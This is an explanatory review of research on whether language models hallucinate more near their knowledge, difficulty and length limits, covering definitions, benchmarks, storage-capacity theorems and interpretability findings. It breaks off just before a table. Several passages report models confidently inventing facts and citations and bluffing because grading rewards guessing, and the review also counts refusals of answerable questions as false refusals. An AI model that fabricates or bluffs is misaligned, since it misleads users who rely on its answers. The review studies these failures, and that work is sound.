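# Does hallucination in language models rise when models operate near the limits of their capacity?

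## What counts as a hallucination, and what counts as a limit

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as true, that is false or has no support in the model's own knowledge or the material it was given. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, and it can produce a wrong date in the same even tone as a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a wrong title and a wrong year. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

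Many people suspect that language models hallucinate most when a task is almost too hard for them. Whether they are right depends on how we define hallucination and which limit we mean.

A model's parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what text it produces. Training sets them in two stages. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well across a huge amount of text, and post-training adjusts them further so that the model gives useful answers. A reasoning model learns during training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that its parameters hold the information in a form that a suitable question can bring out.

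### Falsehood or missing support

Researchers disagree about what a statement must contradict to count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the everyday definition, which counts plausible falsehoods. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject that definition in *HalluLens*. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the input, and they treat truth as a separate matter, which they call factuality.

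Each definition counts some answers as hallucinations that the other does not. Suppose a model trained on text that ends in 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training text, so it is not a hallucination by the HalluLens definition. Now suppose a model guesses a person's birthday that never appeared in its training text. About one guess in 365 will be right, but the right guess has no more support in that text than the wrong ones.

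Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, also count a claim as a hallucination when it lacks support from either the model's parameters or documents in the conversation. They note that researchers can seldom check a claim against everything a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most developers train on. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned something from another source that the Wikipedia article contradicts. Their own benchmark requires the model to cite its sources and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim.

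Some theoretical work defines hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) adopts a framework from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile these camps in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Their example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries may call this a hallucination, because the reply contradicts the source; one who studies general knowledge may not, because the reply is true. Liu and colleagues therefore ask every test to specify a reference world (what is true for the purposes of the test), a view (the part of that world available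 to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). An output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in the reference world under that policy. Claims with the status "unknown" do not count. Bang and colleagues, by contrast, count unverifiable answers as hallucinations in their short-answer test, along with incorrect ones.

This disagreement matters less for short questions with checkable answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the training text contained no errors, it could not support a false statement, so every false statement would also be unsupported. Real training text does contain errors, so it can support some false statements, but the broad definition above covers both kinds of case.

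### Three neighbours of hallucination

A reasoning slip is a wrong step from correct information. Fan and colleagues do not count such slips as hallucinations, and give "1+1=3" as an example of faulty reasoning. Kalai and colleagues count at least some of them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3 (there is one). Two other systems did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Excluding reasoning slips largely rules out, by definition, the possibility that harder mathematics brings more hallucination, while including them means that hallucination rises almost whenever a model gets more sums wrong. A grader who sees only the final answer cannot tell reasoning slips from other errors, so "false answer" is the safer term wherever the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

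In a retrieval failure, a search tool fetches the wrong document and the model reports it faithfully, so the fault lies in the search. A model can also have the right document and attribute to it something it does not contain. Fan and colleagues give an example that is a hallucination on nearly any definition. A model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

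A false statement is a deliberate lie only if the model has the true answer and gives a different one in order to mislead. An answer key cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake, because both are marked wrong. Identifying a lie requires separate evidence of whether the model had the true answer.

A bluff falls between a lie and a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe a model that may register its own uncertainty but that training has pushed towards confident-sounding answers, and they class this as an incentive error rather than hallucination proper. Kalai and colleagues treat the same behaviour as central to hallucination. The exclusion is hard to apply because the formal test that Liu and colleagues propose checks only the claims in the output, so a false bluff fails it regardless of what happened inside the model.

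### Three limits

"The limits of a model's capacity" can mean at least three things.

One limit is storage capacity, the amount of factual information that the parameters can hold. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds. A birthday, one day among 365, takes about eight and a half bits. A model is most likely to lack niche facts, which appear rarely in its training text.

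The second limit is problem difficulty, or how hard a proof, program or puzzle the model can manage. The third is length, or how long a document, conversation or task the model can keep track of before it loses or confuses details. Developers measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One long-document test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses material of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

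These limits call for different remedies. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that come from a poor internal model of a regular pattern, such as miscounting letters, from errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can correct the first kind by working through the problem, for example by spelling out the word and counting its letters, but this won't produce a birthday that isn't stored in its parameters.

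Experiments also find that a model can be close to one limit and far from another. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small simulated grid worlds, where the software always records the true state. It asked them about what was in view, about earlier observations and about the consequences of events such as fire and flood. GPT-5.5, run as a reasoning model, gave false answers to 0.4% of the questions about what was in view, 5.9% of those that depended on memory and 25.3% of those about consequences. Extra reasoning did not reliably help with questions about consequences, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 20.1% without extended thinking and 25.2% with it. Some of the harder levels also contain notices that contradict what the model has observed, so the error rates for consequences partly reflect misleading information as well as difficulty. Even so, a single score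 for "capacity" would hide most of the differences between these kinds of question.

### The difficulty curve

For problem difficulty there is a standard formula, which designers of school and university tests also use:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. This point is the model's capability limit. With a = 1, a model succeeds on 88% of tasks two units below its limit and 12% of tasks two units above it. With a = 2, these figures are 98% and 2%.

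The success rate falls fastest at the limit, but without an abrupt drop. A model occasionally fails at tasks well within its reach and sometimes solves one well beyond it. "Near the limit" therefore refers to a stretch of the curve, and its width depends on *a*.

The same curve can describe the other limits if b stands for the rarity of a fact or the length of a document. Bang and colleagues, for example, sort Wikipedia pages into ten bands of difficulty by how central each page is in the network of links, which they use as a proxy for how often the page's content appears in training text. But a model then needs a separate θ for each kind of task. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model in the HalluWorld tests, had a false-answer rate of 9.3% overall and 47.4% on the questions about consequences.

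The formula gives the chance of a right answer, but not how often the model otherwise states something false or abstains (declines to answer, or says "I don't know").

### Two rates

The overall false-answer rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions. The conditional hallucination rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, and it measures how often the model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one.

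Suppose a model gets 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and it might behave in either of two ways on the hard ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Overall false-answer rate | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 5 of 10 = 50% |
| Hard questions, same habit | 30 | 35 | 35 | 35% | 35 of 70 = 50% |
| Hard questions, more guessing | 30 | 56 | 14 | 56% | 56 of 70 = 80% |

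The model gives seven times as many false answers in the second row as in the first because it lacks the answer more often. It still invents an answer in half of those cases. In the third row, that share is higher. The overall and conditional rates can also move in opposite directions. If the model got 30 hard questions right, 20 wrong and abstained on 50, its overall rate would be four times the rate on easy questions, but its conditional rate would fall to 29%.

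A short identity connects the measures:

overall false-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, and the difficulty curve shows how it falls as tasks get harder. If the conditional rate stays at 50% and a = 1, the overall rate is about 6% two units below the limit, 25% at the limit and 44% two units above it. False answers therefore increase almost automatically near the limit, and only a model that abstained much more often as tasks got harder could avoid this.

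Whether hallucination rises near the limit therefore involves two questions. Does a model give more false answers as tasks get harder? And when it lacks the answer, does it become more likely to invent one? Answering yes to the first question does not answer the second.

The conditional rate understates guessing when lucky guesses are likely, as on a multiple-choice test, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer and is left out of the calculation. The rate also compares models on different questions, since those a strong model misses are usually harder than those a weak model misses.

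### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks differ in which of the two questions their figures answer, and several use the word "hallucination" for different fractions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set models 6,000 factual questions without search tools, and tell them to answer only if confident. A grading model sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Three formulas follow, in which "all" is the sum of the four groups:

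- Accuracy = correct / all
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the conditional rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. The net score depends on both what the model gets right and how often it guesses when unsure. In the invented example, it is 85 on the easy questions, −5 on the hard ones and −26 on the hard ones with more guessing. A guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) points on average before scaling, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have ranked it fourth against the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the hallucination formula but drops questions that had become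 too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed.

SimpleQA results are enough to calculate both rates, because the benchmark's grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's reasoning models. On the same questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The conditional rates, which are wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, are about 33% and 99%. Since the two models got about the same share right, nearly the whole gap in wrong answers comes from how often each abstained.

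The two rates are easy to mix up. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of the same total. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

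HalluLens uses another fraction, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempts. Two models from 2024 score similarly on this measure, with 48% for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the Llama model declined 83% of the questions, and GPT-4o declined only 4%. The conditional rates calculated from the same results, which are wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, are about 9% for the Llama model and 91% for GPT-4o. Bang and colleagues count every refusal on this test as a false refusal, because they chose questions whose answers should be in the model's training data.

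HalluHard counts claims rather than questions, and divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number its grader could extract and verify. If a model leaves out a doubtful claim, that claim isn't counted. A higher HalluHard rate on harder material would mean that a larger share of the model's claims lacked support, but would not show how often the model invented an answer when it could have abstained.

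## Limited storage: why missing facts come out as false answers

Limited memory explains why a model lacks some facts, but not why it makes up an answer when it could answer "I don't know". According to theoretical work from 2026, one reason is that declining to answer only when it lacks a fact also takes memory, because the model has to distinguish the facts it has stored from those it hasn't.

### How much a model can hold

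Researchers can estimate storage capacity by training models on made-up facts. Because they generate the facts at random, they know how many bits each one contains, and they can divide the bits a model retains by its number of parameters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li arrived at about 2 bits per parameter this way. John Morris and colleagues (2025) put the figure at about 3.6 for GPT-style models. They used compression-based measures and separated what a model retains about its particular training data from the general patterns it learns. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, relies on both estimates and treats 2 bits per parameter as roughly the most a model stores under ideal training.

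At these rates, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold between 16 and 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for about 1.9 to 3.4 billion birthdays, if the model stored nothing else and needed no space to record whose birthday was whose.

Li also runs the inference backwards. A model that recalls a given number of facts must have at least enough parameters to hold them, so recall gives a rough indication of size, which the developers of closed models do not disclose. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest are within reach of a model with half a billion parameters, and the hardest include the research field of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

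share correct = α × log10(parameters) + β

Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and the line accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, half the estimates came within a factor of 1.48 of the true figure. The 90% interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

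The estimates also depend on how often a model abstains. On this line, a score eight points lower cuts the estimated size to about a third. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. The choice of questions also creates some of the relationship between score and size, because Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

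Two further results suggest that the test measures storage rather than general skill. First, in models that use only part of their parameters for each word, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number in use. Second, recall at a given size has barely changed over time, while capability per parameter on reasoning tests has doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, recall at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month (about 1.6 a year), too small to distinguish from zero.

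One of Li's examples shows what happens when a model has stored only part of a fact. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that a Chinese hacking contest called Hackergame existed, but it invented the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. GPT-4o lacked the names, but it could have confirmed that the contest existed without inventing any.

### Why invention is cheaper than silence

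Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat factual recall as a membership test. In a large collection of plausible claims, a few are true and the rest count as false. The true claims are selected at random, so no pattern helps to identify them. The model is trained on every true claim and must later give any claim a confidence score between 0 and 1.

This set-up removes the usual causes of error. The training data contain every fact and no mistakes, and the model could avoid all false statements by rejecting anything absent from the data. The only constraint is how many bits of information about the list of facts its parameters retain.

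Guo and Li also assume that facts are sparse, meaning that only a vanishingly small share of plausible claims are true. For example, a question about a dissertation's title has a practically endless number of plausible wrong answers.

Each fact takes more storage when facts are sparser among plausible claims. A counting argument shows that if *n* of *u* plausible claims are true, a model needs about log2(*u*/*n*) + 1.44 bits per fact to record exactly which ones. That comes to 21 bits with a million plausible claims for every fact, and 31 bits with a billion.

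Now suppose the model accepts every fact but also a fraction ε of the non-facts. A single state of its memory then fits any list of facts that lies within the accepted claims, so it needs far fewer distinct states. The cost falls to

bits per fact ≈ log2(1/ε)

and no longer depends on how many falsehoods are possible. Larry Carter and colleagues established this bound in 1978 for data structures such as Bloom filters, which record a set compactly, never miss a member and sometimes accept a non-member. Ten bits per fact give a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and three bits give 12.5%. With three bits for each birthday, about 45 wrong dates would look as good as the right one.

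Each bit of memory lost per fact doubles the false-positive rate, which measures how often the model accepts a claim it has no basis for. That makes it the theorem's closest counterpart to the conditional hallucination rate. The theory therefore predicts that a model with less memory per fact will lack the answer more often and, when it does, will be more likely to invent one.

The full theorem covers confidence scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. If P(x) is the share of facts that receive the score x and Q(x) is the share of non-facts that do, the minimum cost is

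bits per fact = Σ P(x) × log2(P(x) / Q(x))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when facts and non-facts receive the same scores and infinite if facts receive a score that no non-fact ever gets. In the sparse limit, therefore, a model with finite memory cannot give any score only to facts.

Guo and Li prove that there is only one optimal way to use limited memory when training uses log loss, a standard penalty that grows steeply for confident errors. Every fact gets the same high score, most non-facts get zero, and a fraction *q* of the non-facts gets exactly the same score as the facts. Giving doubtful claims a middling score, so that the model could decline to state anything below a threshold, would be a worse use of memory.

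This is because the formula depends only on the non-facts that share a score with some fact. If a non-fact has a middling score that no fact has, the model can lower that score to zero and reduce its penalty without using more memory. The non-facts that remain above zero are the ones the model cannot distinguish from facts, so any threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes the facts. The memory required is log2(1/*q*) bits per fact.

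For plain yes-or-no decisions, the theorem allows a model with limited storage to accept fewer non-facts if it also recalls fewer facts. With 4 bits per fact, a model could recall every fact and accept about 6% of non-facts, or recall half the facts and accept about 0.1% of non-facts.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small models, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some non-facts ended up with the same high scores as the facts. The learned scores used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates, and the models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li. Guo and Li then further trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 items that were either made-up identity numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). It used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum.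 Pretraining made learning faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between information stored and error rate.

These experiments match the theorem's assumptions so closely that we may not be able to infer much about chatbots from them. The models learned from claims labeled true or false, whereas falsehoods in ordinary pretraining text are not labeled.

### When a stored fact comes back wrong

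Users usually ask a model for an answer, not for a verdict on a claim. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse this case. There are N possible questions, each with one of K equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to M of them and keeps what it has learned in B bits. The share of questions it gets wrong is then at least

(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term comes from guessing at answers the model never saw. The first comes from facts that it did see but stored imperfectly. Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate that r bits per fact allow. It follows from a standard result on lossy compression, in which an error rate D requires

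r = log2 K − h(D) − D × log2(K − 1)

bits per fact, where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D).

When each fact has ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. If the model has to spread those 160 bits over 500 facts, it gets at least 65% of them wrong. With 2,000 facts, it gets at least 79% wrong, which is close to the 90% error rate of pure guessing.

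If a model has to answer every question, it can get more right by spreading its memory over all the answers than by storing a few perfectly. In the calculations for 5,000 questions, a model that uses 160 bits to store 48 answers perfectly and guesses the rest gets about 540 right. A model that spreads the same 160 bits over all 5,000 can get about 845 right and 4,155 wrong.

A model that stored 48 answers and declined the other 4,952 questions would give no false answers. But the formula leaves out the storage the model would need to recognize which questions it can answer. Wang and colleagues note that this would take about log2(N choose M) extra bits. For 48 questions out of 5,000, that is nearly 390 bits, more than twice what the answers need. A rougher record with 3 bits per stored question would take only 144 bits, but by Carter's bound it would wrongly mark about 620 of the other questions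 as answerable, and a model that relied on it would make up answers to those.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models. They made up names, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained open-weight models on the pairs using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. An adapter's rank determines its size. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the wrong digit for names it was trained on.

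| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters delayed the rise. On names the models had never seen, the error rate stayed near 90%, as expected from guessing. Rewording the questions also exposed facts the models had stored only weakly. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned 8,192 pairs got 33% of direct questions wrong and 57% of paraphrased ones.

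Facts that depend on one another took up less room. When each stored digit determined the answers to ten questions, the error rate on 8,192 questions fell from 45% to 9%. But the saving was smaller than the theory implies. When 2,868 stored digits determined the answers to 28,672 questions, the error rate was 56%, higher than for 8,192 fully independent facts.

Wang and colleagues caution that adapter rank is only a proxy for capacity, because the training procedure, the architecture and the choice of which weights to adapt also affect how much a model retains. A rough calculation supports this. Based on Qwen3-8B's published dimensions, the smallest adapter has about 3 million weights, while 8,192 random digits contain about 27,000 bits. The adapter had to store less than a hundredth of a bit per weight, yet the model got 70% of the answers wrong. It is more likely that ten passes through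 the data were too few for the model to learn the facts than that the adapter had run out of space.

The experiment also counted any reply without a digit as wrong, so models got no credit for abstaining. It shows that models can misremember facts they have seen, but it cannot show whether they tend to answer falsely rather than abstain.

### Which facts a model loses first

In real training, a model stores facts in the same limited memory as everything else it learns. Learning grammar and common patterns reduces the training error most, because they help to predict almost every sentence, so only the remaining capacity is available for rare facts. In Guo and Li's formulation, the information that the parameters hold about random facts cannot exceed their total information minus what they hold about regular structure.

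*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, a 2025 paper by Zhixuan Pan and colleagues, gives a version of this account. According to Guo and Li, Pan's team generated 400,000 made-up personal profiles and found a sharp threshold in how often a person had to appear in training for a model to recall their details. For people who appeared only four times, a model with about 253 million parameters reached roughly 40% accuracy, while one with 7.2 million parameters made up almost everything. Below the threshold, the models still produced grammatical profiles, but with false details. The format of a profile is a frequent pattern, so it survives compression even when a person's details are lost.

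Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the membership test to a world that has rules. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a rule yields the further fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother. No rule yields the two original facts, which Xu and colleagues call atomic. They divide the information a model takes from its training data into knowledge of the rules, memory of atomic facts, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. If the total is C bits, the rules take R and the record of examples takes G, then a model that recalls all *n* atomic facts has a false-positive rate of at least

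2^(−(C − R − G)/*n*)

This is the earlier bound with a smaller budget. The more a model spends on rules, the more false atomic facts it must accept.

Xu and colleagues trained small models on 24,704 atomic facts along with facts derived from 16, 256 or 6,400 rules, keeping the number of training examples the same. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false atomic facts than models of equal size with fewer rules. Larger models accepted fewer, and with enough capacity the false positives disappeared. The test was severe because the threshold for accepting a claim was the model's confidence in its least certain true fact. Anxin Guo co-wrote both this paper and the membership-testing theorem, so the results extend that work but do not independently confirm it.

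### Do large models run out of room?

The AI company Lamini argued in 2024 that large models have ample room for facts. The raw numbers support this view. An 8-billion-parameter model could in principle hold more than a billion birthdays, and the smallest adapter in the Qwen3-8B experiment failed at a tiny fraction of its theoretical capacity.

Guo and Li answer that the limit that matters is how much information a model devotes to a particular family of facts, which can be far smaller than its parameter count suggests. Common training methods discourage pure memorisation, and regular structure takes precedence. When they trained Qwen3.5-2B, the adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth of what their smallest models stored. Li's results also count against the idea that models have plenty of spare room. If better training could easily have filled it, recall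 at a given size would probably have improved since 2023. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata.

Lamini's objection does refute the idea that the model's memory is literally full. A model can miss a fact because the fact appeared too rarely in training, even when much of the model's capacity is unused. The theorem still applies, because it depends only on how few bits the fact received, not on why. But this makes the account harder to test. Guo and Li do not measure a deployed model's budget for a natural family of facts, such as legal cases, and inferring that budget from the model's mistakes would assume the theorem.

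### Models that learn to abstain

Developers can train a model to abstain even though the theory treats invention as optimal, because the theorem allows a model to abstain if it loses some facts. The falling recall of the later Claude Opus models fits that trade-off. Guo and Li also found that putting more weight on recalling facts during training led models to assign high confidence to more non-facts. They recommend giving more weight to rejecting non-facts.

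However, a model can abstain more often without losing many correct answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and still got almost as many questions right. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of o4-mini's errors were guesses it could have withheld, rather than claims it couldn't distinguish from facts. Limited storage may help explain the errors that gpt-5-thinking-mini still made. The additional errors o4-mini made have more to do with how training and grading reward guessing.

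Other assumptions limit how well the theorems apply to deployed models. Real facts follow patterns, so a model can often infer something about a person from a name or a country without having stored it. The bounds give the least memory required for a given error rate, but a real model may need much more. The bounds also don't cover facts that a model looks up with a search tool, since those take up no space in its parameters.

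The false-positive rate is an average over all false claims, but a question leads a model towards the most plausible ones. If there are a million plausible claims for every fact, a rate of 0.1% still leaves about a thousand falsehoods per fact that look true. How often a model states one of them depends on how it searches among the candidates and when it decides to answer, which the theorems don't cover.

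## Facts a model half knows, and requests that cannot be met

When a model lacks an answer, it can make one up or decline, and which it does may depend on how familiar the question looks. The model might make up answers steadily more often the further a question lies beyond what it knows. Or it might do so most often just beyond that limit, where it has seen a name often enough to treat it as familiar but too rarely to have stored the facts about it. In that case, it would be more likely to make up an answer about a minor painter than about one who never existed.

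Tests from 2026 suggest that, on short factual questions, hallucination peaks when a model half knows the answer. However, models also write code for software packages that have never existed, as long as the names look ordinary.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the tested models had probably trained on them. A second language model writes two follow-up user questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns.

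The grader, also a language model, splits each answer into separate claims, searches the web for the sources the model had to cite, and can open their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Two graduate students labelled more than 120 claims by hand, and the grader agreed with them on existence 97% of the time and on support 88%. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so for those the grader checks the whole response for packages, imports and functions that don't exist.

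Average hallucination rates ranged from 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 85% for GPT-5-nano. Models failed the support check far more often than the existence check. On research questions without web search, Opus 4.5 failed the existence check on 39% of claims and the support check on 84%, so at least 45% of its claims cited a real source that did not support them. Web search cut its existence failures to 7% and its support failures to 30%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search cut existence failures from 28% to 6%, but support failures only from 74% to 52%.

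Fan and colleagues suspect this gap reflects what is available online. Many pages repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself. A model can therefore learn that a paper exists without learning what is in it.

Programming languages show a similar pattern. Averaged over the 17 model set-ups, 35% of responses about Python contained a hallucination, compared with 45% for R, 53% for Scala and 54% for Elixir. Python is by far the most common of the four, and Fan and colleagues see the difference as possible further evidence that models hallucinate more about niche material. But these are overall rates, which could be higher for the rarer languages because models know less about them.

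### Errors in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. In the research conversations, the share of wrong references from the first turn that came back later was 20% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166), 13% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 6% for DeepSeek-Chat, 5% for GPT-5, and about 4% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

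Direct repetition can explain only part of the rise, since most wrong references were never repeated. The follow-up questions may also have become harder. In the legal conversations, for example, Fan and colleagues instruct the simulated user to ask something specific that builds on the discussion, which could make later turns involve rarer facts.

In coding conversations, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a single function or an unusual case, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up.

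### Niche items and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 350 short questions to find out when models abstain and when they make something up. For each of two fields, art and research, they used the same templates to write 50 questions about real but niche items and 50 about invented ones. The niche items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, they asked models for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, which doesn't exist. The other 150 questions, on geography, history and science, were about extremely obscure or invented facts and had no matching set about niche items.

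In both art and research, models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinated far more on the niche ones. Fan and colleagues plot the rates for each model but don't give the numbers. They found no clear difference between subject areas.

The gap isn't just a result of models lacking the niche answers more often. For invented items, the overall and conditional rates are the same, because no model can correctly name the gallery that represents a painting that doesn't exist. Models sometimes answer niche items correctly, which makes the conditional rate for those items higher than the overall rate. So if the overall rate is higher for niche items than for invented ones, the conditional rate must be higher by at least as much.

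Fan and colleagues suggest that invented items leave no consistent trace in the training text, while niche items often leave some. A guess about a niche item therefore has some chance of being right, which creates an incentive to guess. Bang and colleagues had also found earlier that models can often detect when an entity doesn't exist.

However, the shared templates control only for the wording around a name. Other invented names in the test include Mount Everbriar and a town called Port-Lys, which sound like places in a fantasy novel. Models may have abstained because the names sounded made up, and might have done worse with more ordinary names.

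GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes a mechanism that would produce this gap. The researchers traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with a particular concept. In their account, a "can't answer" circuit is on by default. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch the circuit off and let the model answer. A name such as Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, may also be familiar enough to switch it off even if the model lacks the requested fact, in which case the model makes up an answer.

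*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already described a similar mechanism in the open-weight Gemma 2 models. By changing the internal activity linked to recognition, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. These interventions are stronger evidence of this mechanism than a correlation would be. The researchers found the same activity patterns in the version of the model without chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

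A simplified model shows what this account predicts. Suppose a model answers whenever it recognises a name, and recognises every name whose facts it can recall. Then

overall false-answer rate = share recognised − share recalled

A model should be able to recognize some names without recalling the facts about them, because it probably needs fewer examples to learn that a name exists than to learn those facts. The table applies the difficulty curve to both recognition and recall, with a = 1 and the assumption that recognition falls to one half at a point three units beyond where recall does.

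| Distance beyond the capability limit | Recalled | Recognised | Overall false-answer rate | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (well known) | 88% | 99% | 11% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 45% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 82% | 64% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 48% |
| 5 (almost unknown) | 1% | 12% | 11% | 11% |

The overall rate peaks past the limit, halfway between the points where recall and recognition fall to one half, while the conditional rate falls throughout. On this account, a model gives the most false answers just beyond what it can recall, but its tendency to invent falls as facts get rarer, because more of the names look unfamiliar. The gap of three units is arbitrary, and a smaller gap would give a lower peak.

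Models seem to differ in whether they answer or refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three small open-weight models 784 factual questions. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, appeared to answer by default, the reverse of the pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2. Kazei found an internal feature that triggered the opening words of a refusal, but no comparable feature for made-up answers. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results for questions about events before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

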